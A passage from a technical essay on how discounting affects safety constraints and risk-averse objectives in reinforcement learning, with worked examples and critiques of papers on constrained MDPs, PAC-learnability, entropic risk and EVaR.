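This term becomes negligible only when H is far longer than the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, H must be at least 917 for the term to fall below one step's maximum reward or cost. The paper proposes a stricter limit to make the term small, but without an assumption about later violations, a guarantee through step 917 requires a discounted limit about 10,000 times smaller than β.

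### Bringing γ close to 1

As γ approaches 1, each policy's discounted risk approaches its probability of ever failing. So for any finite set of policies that differ in this probability, discounting ranks them correctly once γ is high enough. The required γ can be very close to 1. If the robot on the slope is safe for 10,000 steps before its 300 dangerous ones begin, discounting ranks A and B correctly only when γ is above about 0.99984, instead of 0.981.

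Raising γ further creates the opposite problem when no policy is perfectly safe. If every policy has at least some minimum hazard at every step, they are all certain to fail eventually, like the machine at either speed. Even with a minimum hazard of one in a million, the chance of surviving 10 million steps is at most 1 in 22,000. Since the probability of ever failing is 1 for every policy, it can't be used to rank them, and no policy can satisfy a limit below 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted risks approach 1 too. With γ = 0.999999, the machine's discounted risk is 0.999 at full speed and 0.990 at reduced speed.

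The small gap between these values and 1 is still informative. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives

$$\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}{1-\gamma}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(\tau>t)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[\tau]\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1.$$

The sum adds the chances of still being intact after each step, and without discounting it equals the average time to failure. For the machine, the rescaled gaps are 999 and 9,901, close to the true averages of 1,000 and 10,000 steps. When failure is inevitable, a discount factor near 1 therefore ranks policies by their average time to failure.

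The best case for discounting in systems that run indefinitely is that it distinguishes early failure from late failure. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) applies discounting to temporal logic, a formal language for properties such as "the machine always works". In ordinary temporal logic such a property is either true or false, and it is false for any machine that must eventually break, however long the machine lasts. In the discounted version, a run that breaks permanently at step τ gets the value 1 − γ^τ. With γ = 0.99, breaking at step 10 gives 0.10 and breaking at step 300 gives 0.95. The average value over runs is 1 minus the discounted risk.

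They also object that a tiny change in the model can reverse a true-or-false verdict. The probability of ever failing has the same defect. It is 0 for a machine with no hazard and 1 for a machine with a constant hazard of one in a billion per step, though no engineer could measure the difference. With γ = 0.99, the discounted risk rises only from 0 to about one in 10 million. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues prove in general that their discounted values change continuously with the numbers in the model. This makes them more stable than the probability of ever failing, but no more stable than the probability of failing within a stated number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the same hazard gives a failure probability of about one in a million.

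In control engineering, the difficulty can leave a controller with no admissible action. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, study a system whose random disturbances may be arbitrarily large. If the disturbances are normally distributed, for instance, no controller can eliminate the chance of violating a constraint, and the expected number of violations over unlimited time is infinite. They therefore limit the discounted sum of violation probabilities but do not discount the performance cost. At each step, the controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again. They prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, so does every later one, and that the controlled system satisfies the original discounted limit.

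Discounting weakens protection against later violations. Yan, Goulart and Cannon prove that, with a standard choice of feedback rule, their controller converges over time to the one that would be optimal without any safety constraint, so in the long run the constraint no longer affects what the controller does. With γ = 0.99, even a system in permanent violation from step 1,000 onwards would add only 0.0043 to the discounted sum. The follow-up *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) presents this as a trade-off between short-term and long-term behaviour, which the designer sets through the discount factor. This is reasonable if early violations are worse, but the theorem bounds the wrong quantity if a violation at step 1,000 is as harmful as one at step 1.

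### Waiting forever

Discounting can also make it optimal never to finish a task. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) consider a planner that minimises cost and can reach its goal at a finite total cost. They prove that if the planner can also go round in a cycle, there are positive step costs and a discount factor for which the optimal discounted plan cycles forever, even though its undiscounted cost is infinite.

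In their example, a robot moves along positions 0 to 5, starting at 0 with the goal at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so without discounting the walk to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also stay at position 0 by pushing against the wall, at a cost of 1 per push. With discounting, pushing forever costs 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, pushing costs 10 and the walk costs 11.4, so the robot stays at the wall. At γ = 0.95, pushing costs 20 and the walk costs 13.1, so the robot goes to the goal. Its choice changes at about γ = 0.916.

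Choosing γ close to 1 solves this problem, because the discounted cost of pushing forever grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the walk never costs more than 15. In general, if waiting costs 1 per step and reaching the goal costs C in total, any γ above 1 − 1/C is high enough. But the designer has to know C, at least roughly, before choosing γ. Georgiev and colleagues consider discounting a heuristic and prefer to end the process at the goal, after which no further costs accrue. They also examine minimising the average cost per step, with the robot returning to the start and receiving a bonus each time it reaches the goal. This can also fail if the bonus is outside a certain range, because a cycle elsewhere may then have a lower average cost.

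The same thing can happen when the discounted quantity is risk. Suppose that no crew is coming for the robot on the slope. It can walk off at any time, with a 5% chance of a fatal fall, or keep standing there, with a 0.1% chance at each step that the slope gives way. With γ = 0.95, the discounted risk is 0.048 for walking off now and 0.019 for standing still forever. Waiting a while before walking off falls in between. A robot that minimises discounted risk therefore stays where it is. If it reconsiders at the next step, it faces the same choice, so it never leaves, and the slope eventually gives way with probability 1.

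## Why algorithms discount risk anyway

The robot would walk off the slope at once if it minimised its probability of failure instead of its discounted risk. Designers still discount risk, mainly because doing so makes learning algorithms behave better. If the agent discounts its reward but not its risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki allow, it may never settle on a policy.

### Different discount factors for reward and risk

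Their algorithm merges the two criteria into one weighted objective:

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(x)=\xi V^{\pi}(x)-\rho^{\pi}(x).$$

Here V is the expected return, ρ is the undiscounted risk, and the weight ξ sets how much risk a unit of reward is worth. The designer chooses only the risk limit. The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, to find out whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ step by step, learning a new policy each time, until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

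To see what can go wrong at a fixed ξ, suppose the agent can either run the machine from the first section at full speed or retire it for good. Running earns 1 per step with a hazard of 0.001, while retirement earns nothing and carries no risk. Let γ be 0.99 for reward and 1 for risk, and let ξ = 0.005.

- If the agent plans to retire the machine at the next step, running it once more adds 0.005 in weighted reward and only 0.001 in risk, so it prefers to run.
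- If the agent plans to run the machine forever, the weighted return is 0.005 × 91 = 0.455, but a wreck is certain and costs 1, so it prefers to retire.

An algorithm that fully evaluates each policy before improving it will switch between these two forever. The same happens for any ξ between 0.001 and about 0.011.

The best plan is to run the machine for 161 steps and then retire it. A reward t steps ahead is worth 0.005 × 0.99^t, which shrinks with t, but the penalty for failure is 1 whenever it happens. After step 160, the reward no longer justifies the risk. This plan scores 0.23, compared with 0 for retiring at once and −0.545 for running forever. No stationary policy can carry it out, because the working machine is in the same state at step 10 as at step 200.

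Geibel and Wysotzki trace the oscillation to this mismatch. Their algorithm searches only stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and the best policy for the weighted objective is generally not among them. In a small grid with different discount factors, the algorithm did settle, but they attribute this to a learning rate that falls to zero. Such a learning rate eventually stops the policy from changing, whether or not it is the best one.

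Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out what optimal policies look like when the discount factors differ. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that even with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy may fall short of the optimum by some fixed amount. In such problems, there is always an optimal policy that depends on the step number up to some point and is stationary from then on. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria* that adding the step number to the state turns the problem into an ordinary discounted one, though the number of states becomes infinite.

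Under constraints, the optimal policy may also have to randomise before it becomes stationary. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that this requires at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. For example, if the designer limits the machine's failure probability to 10%, the best policy is to run it for 105 steps, run it for one more with probability 0.31, and then retire it, for an expected return of about 63. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm to compute such policies, but Geibel and Wysotzki could not use it because it requires both discount factors to be below 1.

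Another approach is to keep the different factors and look for the best stationary deterministic policy. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* does this with mixed integer programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. The result may be far from the true optimum. For example, with a 10% limit, the only stationary deterministic policy allowed for the machine is to retire it immediately, which earns nothing.

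Using the same discount factor for reward and risk removes the conflict, because the weighted objective can then be treated as a single reward, as in the Lagrangian method. For a finite MDP, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence to an optimal stationary policy. In the constrained problem, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a stationary policy can be optimal, although it may need to randomise.

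Both discount factors can equal 1 if every policy eventually ends the process, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank control task. They also allow policies that never end it, provided that these have infinite cost. If the reward has to be discounted, the remaining option is to discount the risk too. For the machine with ξ = 0.005, one more step then adds 0.00099 to the discounted risk, and running forever gives a total of 0.09. Running is now better in both comparisons, so the algorithm stops switching and settles on running forever, which is certain to wreck the machine.

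### Updates that shrink errors

Even when risk is the only criterion, discounting makes it easier to compute. The agent typically starts with a guess of the risk from each state and repeatedly replaces it with a value calculated from its guesses for the possible next states. With discounting, this update is a contraction, which means the largest gap between any two sets of guesses shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each time. The update leaves the correct values unchanged, so repeating it shrinks the error in the agent's guesses towards zero. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this property crucial for the convergence of standard learning methods.

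Li and colleagues point out that the undiscounted equation for safety generally lacks a unique solution. The equation sets the value of an unsafe state to 0 and the value of a safe state to the average value of its possible successors. A retired machine stays retired, so the equation for its value v reduces to v = v. The correct value is 1, since a retired machine never fails, but 0.3 also satisfies the equation. If the agent starts with 0.3, updates will never correct it, and the agent will keep treating retirement as 70% likely to end in a wreck.

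Their solution is a safety discount factor γ_h, which changes the equation to

$$v(s)=g(s)\big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big],$$

where g(s) is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one, and s′ is the next state. The value of a safe state is now a fixed amount 1 − γ_h plus γ_h times the average value of its successors. For the retired machine, this becomes v = (1 − γ_h) + γ_h v, and the only solution is 1. With γ_h = 0.99, a first guess of 0.3 has an error of 0.7, which falls to 0.693 after one update and below 0.007 after 459.

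This works in general. If we apply the update to two sets of guesses and subtract the results, the fixed amounts cancel. The difference that remains in each state is at most γ_h times the average gap between the guesses for the next states, and so at most γ_h times the largest gap. The same bound holds when the agent picks the best action in each state, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries.

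The guarantee weakens as γ_h approaches 1. Reducing an error to a hundredth of its size takes up to 459 updates with γ_h = 0.99, but up to about 46,000 with γ_h = 0.9999. Of the two, only the larger value makes a discounted limit nearly exact over 1,000 steps, so a designer who wants a number close to the failure probability may have to accept much slower learning.

Contraction guarantees convergence, but updates can also converge without it. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and starts with a failure probability of 1 for error states and 0 for all others, then after n undiscounted updates for a fixed policy, its values are exactly the probabilities of failing within n steps. So for a 1,000-step limit, 1,000 updates give the exact answer. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also finds discounting unnecessary for convergence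 over a bounded number of steps, though it says discounting can still help learning in practice.

Over unlimited time, an algorithm can keep a lower and an upper bound on each probability and update both. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find the policy most likely to reach a target. The bounds can get stuck if the agent can move among a group of states forever. In the paper's example, the bounds for the starting state stop at 0.5 and 1. Merging each such group into a single state solves this problem without discounting.

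### Failures too rare to observe

Besides this computational difficulty, a more fundamental one arises when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask which objectives are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. For any tolerance ε and error probability δ, a PAC algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

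An objective written in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. This condition allows "no failure in the first 1,000 steps" but excludes "no failure ever", because a failure could come after any number of steps.

The argument uses two environments that look almost the same. In both, the agent has two actions, each of which usually leaves it where it is. In the first environment, action 1 has a small probability p of leading to a harmless state, where the agent then stays, and action 2 has the same probability of leading to a bad state. The second environment swaps the actions. An agent that always takes the safe action never reaches the bad state, but one that always takes the other action eventually reaches it with probability 1.

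The agent can tell the environments apart only by seeing one of the rare transitions. If p is one in a million, there is only a 1% chance of seeing one in 10,000 trials. Otherwise, the agent has to guess, and in at least one of the environments it will be wrong at least half the time. For a tolerance below 1, this leads to a minimum number of samples:

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For an error probability of δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 1.6 million samples if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is guaranteed to be enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar impossibility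 result for safety objectives, also using slightly different environments that are likely to produce identical samples.

Discounting makes the problem learnable by assigning very little risk to the wrong guess. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, always taking the wrong action has a discounted risk of only 0.0001. If the tolerance is 0.01, both actions count as near-optimal, so the agent can pick either without learning which one leads to certain failure.

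Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain this in terms of continuity. They prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of a run can change its score by no more than that tolerance. With γ = 0.99, the weight of a failure falls below 0.01 by step 459, so later failures can be ignored at that tolerance. Without discounting, a failure after a billion safe steps can still change the score from 0 to 1.

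A fixed time limit also meets this condition. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always takes the wrong action fails with probability 0.001, and the objective is learnable without discounting. PAC-learnability is therefore a reason to limit how far ahead the agent looks, which a designer can do by setting a number of steps.

Prior knowledge can help too. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the minimum for this example drops to about 1,600 samples, and Palasamudram and colleagues note that PAC algorithms exist for this case. When the smallest probability is unknown, their algorithm starts with a guess of 1/2 and halves it at each stage, along with the tolerance and the error probability. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But the stage at which this begins depends on unknown properties of the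 environment, so the designer cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

### Learning with one risk and checking another

Equal discount factors allow convergence, but they also make the weighted objective equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out (up to a one-step shift in when the penalty applies). Dividing the objective by ξ does not change which policy is best, and it gives the expected return minus 1/ξ times the discounted risk. With ξ = 0.005, the penalty is 200.

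This brings back their own objection to penalties, that the designer cannot tell from them how likely failure is. With a penalty of 200 and γ = 0.99, the agent will keep running any machine that earns 1 per step and has a hazard below about 1 in 198. It will therefore run both a machine with a hazard of 1 in 10,000, which has a 9.5% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and one with a hazard of 1 in 250, which has a 98% chance.

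Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its policy with the discounted risk but also estimates the undiscounted risk. The algorithm compares the undiscounted estimate with the limit to determine whether to stop raising ξ. This requires two risk estimates for every state, which they do not consider a major problem. In the machine example, the algorithm would test the policy of running the machine forever, estimate its undiscounted risk as 1, and return to the policy of retiring it. In their grid experiment, the compromise produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk.

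The check can reject a dangerous policy, but the agent still searches for policies using the discounted risk, and may never try one that would pass. At ξ = 0, it looks for the policy with the lowest discounted risk. If the robot on the slope has only the two original options and γ = 0.95, it will wait 300 steps for the crew, with a 26% chance of destruction. This fails a 10% limit, so the algorithm would find no acceptable policy, even though walking off at once has only a 5% risk. Reward plays no part at ξ = 0, so the designer could avoid this particular mistake by not discounting risk in the first stage.

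In the workshop paper *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) insist that a safety probability "cannot be discounted". They want a deterministic policy that is the best possible in every state, subject to a limit on the probability of failure. Their method discounts the reward but not the risk. They also found that a simple learning algorithm can become unstable.

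In their example, an agent stands between a failure state on its left and a goal on its right, with one more position between it and the goal. Each step adds a penalty of 1, so a shorter episode has a lower total penalty, even if it ends in failure. The agent chooses left or right and moves that way with probability 0.7. From the second position, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first. The limit on the failure probability is 0.85.

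Suppose the agent's policy is to head right. Heading left once and then right on any later visit has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to heading left. But always heading left has a failure probability of 0.89, which is over the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. In a larger grid, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki found that, for a wide range of limits around 0.8, simple value iteration classified policies as safe when they exceeded the limit.

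Their remedy is to calculate the failure probability over 1 step, then 2, and so on, and to permanently exclude any action whose failure probability exceeds the limit at any horizon. The set of allowed actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. The method may exclude actions that would have been acceptable, but it doesn't need to discount risk.

Discounting the risk would not have fixed the instability. If the agent applies the reward discount factor of 0.95 to the risk, the discounted risk is 0.76 for heading left once and 0.82 for always heading left. With a limit of 0.8, the agent still switches back and forth. Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies to a fixed weight ξ, whereas here the agent tests each action against a hard limit.

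## Discounting inside risk-averse objectives

When risk means the spread of returns rather than a catastrophic event, designers usually make an agent cautious by replacing the expected return with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Discounting makes the agent progressively less risk-averse towards later outcomes.

A standard example is the entropic risk measure (ERM). For an uncertain amount X, it is

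$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

The entropic risk measure (ERM) of X is the sure amount that the agent considers as good as X. Its exponential makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and β sets how much more. The ERM approaches the ordinary expectation as β approaches 0, and the worst possible outcome as β grows without limit.

For example, suppose a difficult job has a 5% chance of damaging a machine, which costs 10 to repair, and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is 0.5. With β = 1, the ERM is −7.0, so the agent would pay up to 7.0 to avoid the job.

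### How risk aversion fades

In *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) prove that for any positive constant c,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[cX]=c\cdot\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta c}[X].$$

The aversion parameter β and the outcome X appear in the exponent only as a product, so scaling an outcome by c also scales the effective aversion by c. Discounting scales an outcome at step t by γ^t, so the agent evaluates it with an aversion of βγ^t instead of β. With β = 1 and γ = 0.95, the aversion is about 0.08 at step 50.

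| Step at which the job comes up | Aversion βγ^t | Most the agent would pay at that step to avoid the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.51 |

The payment and the possible damage fall at the same step, so time preference alone can't explain the decline. A risk-neutral agent with the same discount factor would pay 0.5 at every step. By step 100, the risk-averse agent pays almost the same amount.

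Now suppose a customer offers 1 for the job at every step, and the owner repairs any damage before the next step. The agent's best plan is to refuse the offers at steps 0 to 38 and accept every later one, although the job is equally dangerous each time. Hau and colleagues show that the best policy for a discounted ERM generally depends on the step number, even over unlimited time.

If the agent instead makes a new plan at every step, treating the present as step 0, it always refuses. It keeps planning to accept the job 39 steps later, but when that step arrives, it refuses again. The same β can therefore lead to very different behaviour depending on whether the agent follows its original plan or makes a new one at each step.

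Assigning a larger loss to the damage delays the point at which the agent stops being cautious but doesn't prevent it. With γ = 0.95, the agent treats a loss of 100 at step 95 almost the same as a loss of 10 at step 50, so each tenfold increase in the loss keeps it cautious for only about 45 more steps.

Hau and colleagues use the decreasing aversion to compute good policies. Their algorithm plans with the ERM up to some step T′ and then switches to the best risk-neutral policy. The loss from switching, measured by the discounted ERM, is at most

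$$\frac{\beta\,\gamma^{2T'}\Delta^2}{8},$$

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.95, ignoring risk from step 100 onwards costs at most 0.002, out of a maximum return of 20. This makes the computation easier, but it doesn't show that the later risks are small. The bound is small because the objective gives them so little weight.

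Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel had already studied exponential utility in discounted MDPs in 1987, and later researchers credit them with establishing results for the ERM similar to those of Hau and colleagues.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that risk aversion fades for a much wider class of objectives. Their result covers any utility function with a positive slope and a continuous, bounded second derivative over the range of possible returns. Rewards must be bounded, and the discount weights must fall to zero and have a finite sum. Under these conditions, the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent as time passes.

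The proof uses D_t, the sum of the remaining discount weights, which limits how much the rest of a run can change the total return. With γ = 0.95, this sum is 20 at step 0, 1.5 at step 50 and 0.12 at step 100. A smooth utility curve is almost a straight line over a narrow enough range, and an agent with a straight-line utility is risk-neutral. The error from treating the curve as straight, relative to the amount still at stake, shrinks in proportion to D_t. Any remaining risk aversion affects the agent's choice between two actions only when their expected values are very close.

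The theorem's conditions exclude some common choices. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, so the theorem doesn't apply to them over unlimited time. It also doesn't apply to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen worst share of outcomes, because its utility function has a kink. Moghimi and colleagues note that an agent that optimises only CVaR can become indifferent to all remaining outcomes once it has accumulated enough reward. This is worse than risk neutrality, because the agent no longer tries to improve its average return.

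### Discounting is not the same as a random ending

Uncertain termination justifies discounting an expected return and gives the discounted risk of failure an exact meaning. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that this justification fails when the agent is averse to the spread of its return.

Their example has a single state, a single action and a reward of −0.2 per step. In the discounted version, γ is 0.9, so every run has a return of −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. Because the return is certain, the ERM is also −2 for every β.

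In the other version, nothing is discounted, but the process continues after each step with probability 0.9. (The paper writes this continuation probability as ε, so the termination probability is 1 − ε.) A run lasts 10 steps on average, which again gives an expected return of −2. But one run in ten ends after a single step and costs only 0.2, while about one in eight lasts more than 20 steps and costs more than 4. If every step costs 0.2, including the last, the ERM is

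$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.1\,e^{0.2\beta}}{1-0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}}.$$

| Aversion β | ERM with discounting | ERM with a random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expectation) | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −2.2 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −6.1 |
| 0.53 or more | −2 | no finite value |

The value becomes infinite because very long runs, though rare, accumulate large losses. Each additional step multiplies a run's probability by 0.9 and its weight in the ERM by e^(0.2β). If the product of these factors is 1 or more, longer runs contribute at least as much as shorter ones, and the sum diverges. This happens when β is at least 0.527. A proof in the paper omits the loss from the final step, which changes the ERM at β = 0.4 from −3.7 to −3.5 but doesn't affect the threshold.

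Discounting preserves the average effect of the random ending but removes the variation between runs. The average is enough for an agent that maximises expected return, but a risk-averse agent must also account for the variation. If the ending is real and the owner has to pay the actual total, −3.7 is the right value at β = 0.4, and −2 leaves out the risk. If the process never ends and γ only represents a preference for later costs, −2 is correct.

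### Total reward without discounting

When the process can actually end, Su and colleagues recommend modelling the ending explicitly and summing rewards without discounting, which is called the total-reward criterion. With γ = 1, the risk aversion βγ^t stays at β, so the decision problem in a given state is the same at step 10 as at step 200. They prove that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for the ERM as long as the optimal value is finite. Unlike earlier results, theirs covers problems with both positive and negative rewards.

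The computation replaces each state's value v with e^(−βv). For a fixed policy, this transformed value is a weighted sum of the transformed values of the next states. Each weight is a transition probability multiplied by e^(−βr), where r is the reward. In the one-state example, the weight on continuing is 0.9e^(0.2β), the same factor that made the value infinite above. With more states, the weights form a matrix, and the ERM is finite only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. Su and colleagues adapt value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming to this equation.

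The main restriction is that the process must eventually end under every stationary policy, which excludes a plant that the model allows to run forever. For the ERM, the designer must also choose a β small enough to keep the value finite. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the exponential update to be a contraction without discounting.

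The criterion also doesn't always treat early and late failures equally. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it is wrecked at step τ, for a total reward of τ. Then

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[\tau]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta\tau}\big],$$

and the expectation on the right is the discounted risk with γ = e^(−β). For policies that earn the same reward per step, maximising the total-reward ERM is therefore exactly the same as minimising a discounted risk. With β = 0.01, this corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99. If the wreck itself does serious harm, the designer has to include that harm separately.

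Another drawback of the ERM is that β is hard to interpret, partly because its effect depends on the units. Hau and colleagues point out that the same agent may prefer one investment when it counts profits in dollars and another when it counts them in cents. The entropic value at risk (EVaR) avoids this by replacing β with a probability level α between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[X]=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X]+\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big).$$

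For each β, the bracket gives a level that X falls below with probability at most α. The EVaR is the highest of these levels. A smaller α means more caution. Multiplying all outcomes by the same positive factor multiplies the EVaR by that factor.

In the one-state example with a random ending, the EVaR at α = 0.1 is −9.4, so costs exceed 9.4 in at most 10% of runs. The actual share is below 1%, so the bound is very loose here. The ERM is −∞ for large β, but the EVaR is still finite because it is the highest level over all β, and those values of β never give that level.

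If the return is discounted, risk aversion fades over time under EVaR as it does under ERM. Hau and colleagues prove that, when some β attains the maximum in the definition of EVaR, an optimal EVaR policy is also optimal for ERM with that β. The same β applies to the whole plan, so the agent's aversion at step t is again βγ^t, and the agent is less cautious about late risks than early ones.

Su and colleagues illustrate the total-reward EVaR with a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 to 7. Each bet succeeds with probability 0.68, and the gambler can quit at any time. The reward is the final capital, or −1 if the gambler goes broke, and the game also ends at a capital of 7. The optimal policies depend on α as follows:

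- At α = 0.2, the gambler quits immediately and keeps the starting capital.
- At α = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 whenever the capital is above 1 and quits at 1, so ruin is impossible. From a capital of 4, this policy reaches 7 with a probability of about 91% and otherwise stops at 1.
- At α = 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets, and every simulated game ends in either ruin or a capital of 7.

The gambler also risks ruin at α = 0.7. These policies are easy to inspect because they are stationary, but α is not the probability of ruin. A designer who needs to keep that probability below 1% has to compute it separately or impose a limit on it.

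These methods require the transition probabilities. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from observed transitions by updating its estimate of an action's value each time it tries that action. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate in proportion to z, the newly observed value minus the old estimate. The risk-averse version changes it in proportion to 1 − e^(−βz). With β = 1, an observed value 2 above the estimate raises the estimate by 0.86 times the learning rate, while one 2 below lowers it by 6.4 times the learning rate.

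Without discounting, this update may not be a contraction. The convergence proof relies on other properties and requires every surprise to stay within bounds that the designer sets in advance. If the bounds are too narrow, the algorithm may miss a good solution. If they are too wide, it may take a very long time to detect that β is too high for the value to be finite.

Su, Hau and colleagues tested the algorithm on the gambling problem and on a small grid with a cliff. In both, its EVaR at α = 0.2 approached the value from linear programming after about 20,000 samples. But the returns reported for the cliff suggest that the policy for α = 0.6 isn't optimal. It averaged −0.07, while the policy for α = 0.2 averaged 1.92 and always earned more than 0. An EVaR can't be below the worst outcome or above the average, so by these figures the policy for α = 0.2 has the higher EVaR even at α = 0.6.

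### Constant aversion and nested risk measures

It is also possible to keep the discount factor and prevent aversion from fading. The exact calculation for a discounted ERM works backwards from later steps, using aversion βγ^t at step t. A designer can use β at every step instead:

$$v_t(s)=\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta}\big[r+\gamma\,v_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

At each step, the agent applies the same risk aversion to the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a recursion of this kind for discounted linear control problems in 1995. With β = 1, the agent in the job example now refuses the customer's offer at every step and has no reason to change its plan later.

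The disadvantage is that the value now depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the machine has a 5% chance of damage at step 50, with γ = 0.95 and a repair cost of 10. If the outcome is unknown until step 50, the recursion gives a value of −0.54. If an inspection at step 1 reveals whether the damage will happen, the value is −0.056, even though the probability, cost and date of the damage are the same. The agent would therefore pay for early information even if it could not act on it.

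This recursion is a nested risk measure, which applies a measure of risk at every step instead of once to the total return. Without discounting, nesting the ERM gives the same value as applying it once, so the problem doesn't arise. Hau and colleagues note that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, the ERM family, which includes the expectation and the worst case as limits, is the only one with this property. The value of other nested measures depends on the order in which the agent receives rewards and information, so designers can't easily tell how much caution a given setting will produce.

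Nested CVaR can give extreme results. For five independent rewards, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of the worst tenth of totals is −3.9, but nesting the same measure over the five steps gives −8.8. The nested calculation effectively averages only the outcomes in which every reward falls in its own worst tenth, which have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000.

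Without discounting, nested CVaR can be infinite even for a process that is certain to end. Su and colleagues prove this with their one-state example, which contradicts an earlier published theorem. If the process continues with probability 0.9, the worst 90% of transitions are all continuations. A nested CVaR over this worst 90% therefore gives continuation a probability of 1 at every step. The resulting cost is infinite, although the expected cost is only 2 and the measure excludes only the best 10% of outcomes at each step.

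Hau and colleagues compared constant and fading aversion in five simulated problems, each lasting 100 steps. They scored every policy by the EVaR of its discounted return at α = 0.1, which they write as a confidence level of 0.9. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Machine replacement | Gambler's ruin | Inventory 1 | Inventory 2 | River swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR with fading aversion | −6.73 | 5.34 | 67.4 | 189 | 303 |
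| Same method with constant aversion | −10.00 | 4.17 | 64.6 | 188 | 217 |
| Nested EVaR | −10.00 | 4.61 | 0.0 | 164 | 217 |
| Nested CVaR | −10.00 | −0.02 | 0.0 | 132 | 217 |
| Risk-neutral | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |

The risk-neutral policy beat nested EVaR in four of the five problems, so nesting is a poor way to approximate the EVaR of the discounted return. But the comparison doesn't show that constant aversion is a mistake, because the score discounts late losses before measuring their risk. A policy that protects against late losses may therefore score lower, even if a designer considers them as serious as early ones. The experiment would also have to report undiscounted losses to settle which policy such a designer should prefer.

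### Choosing time and risk preferences separately

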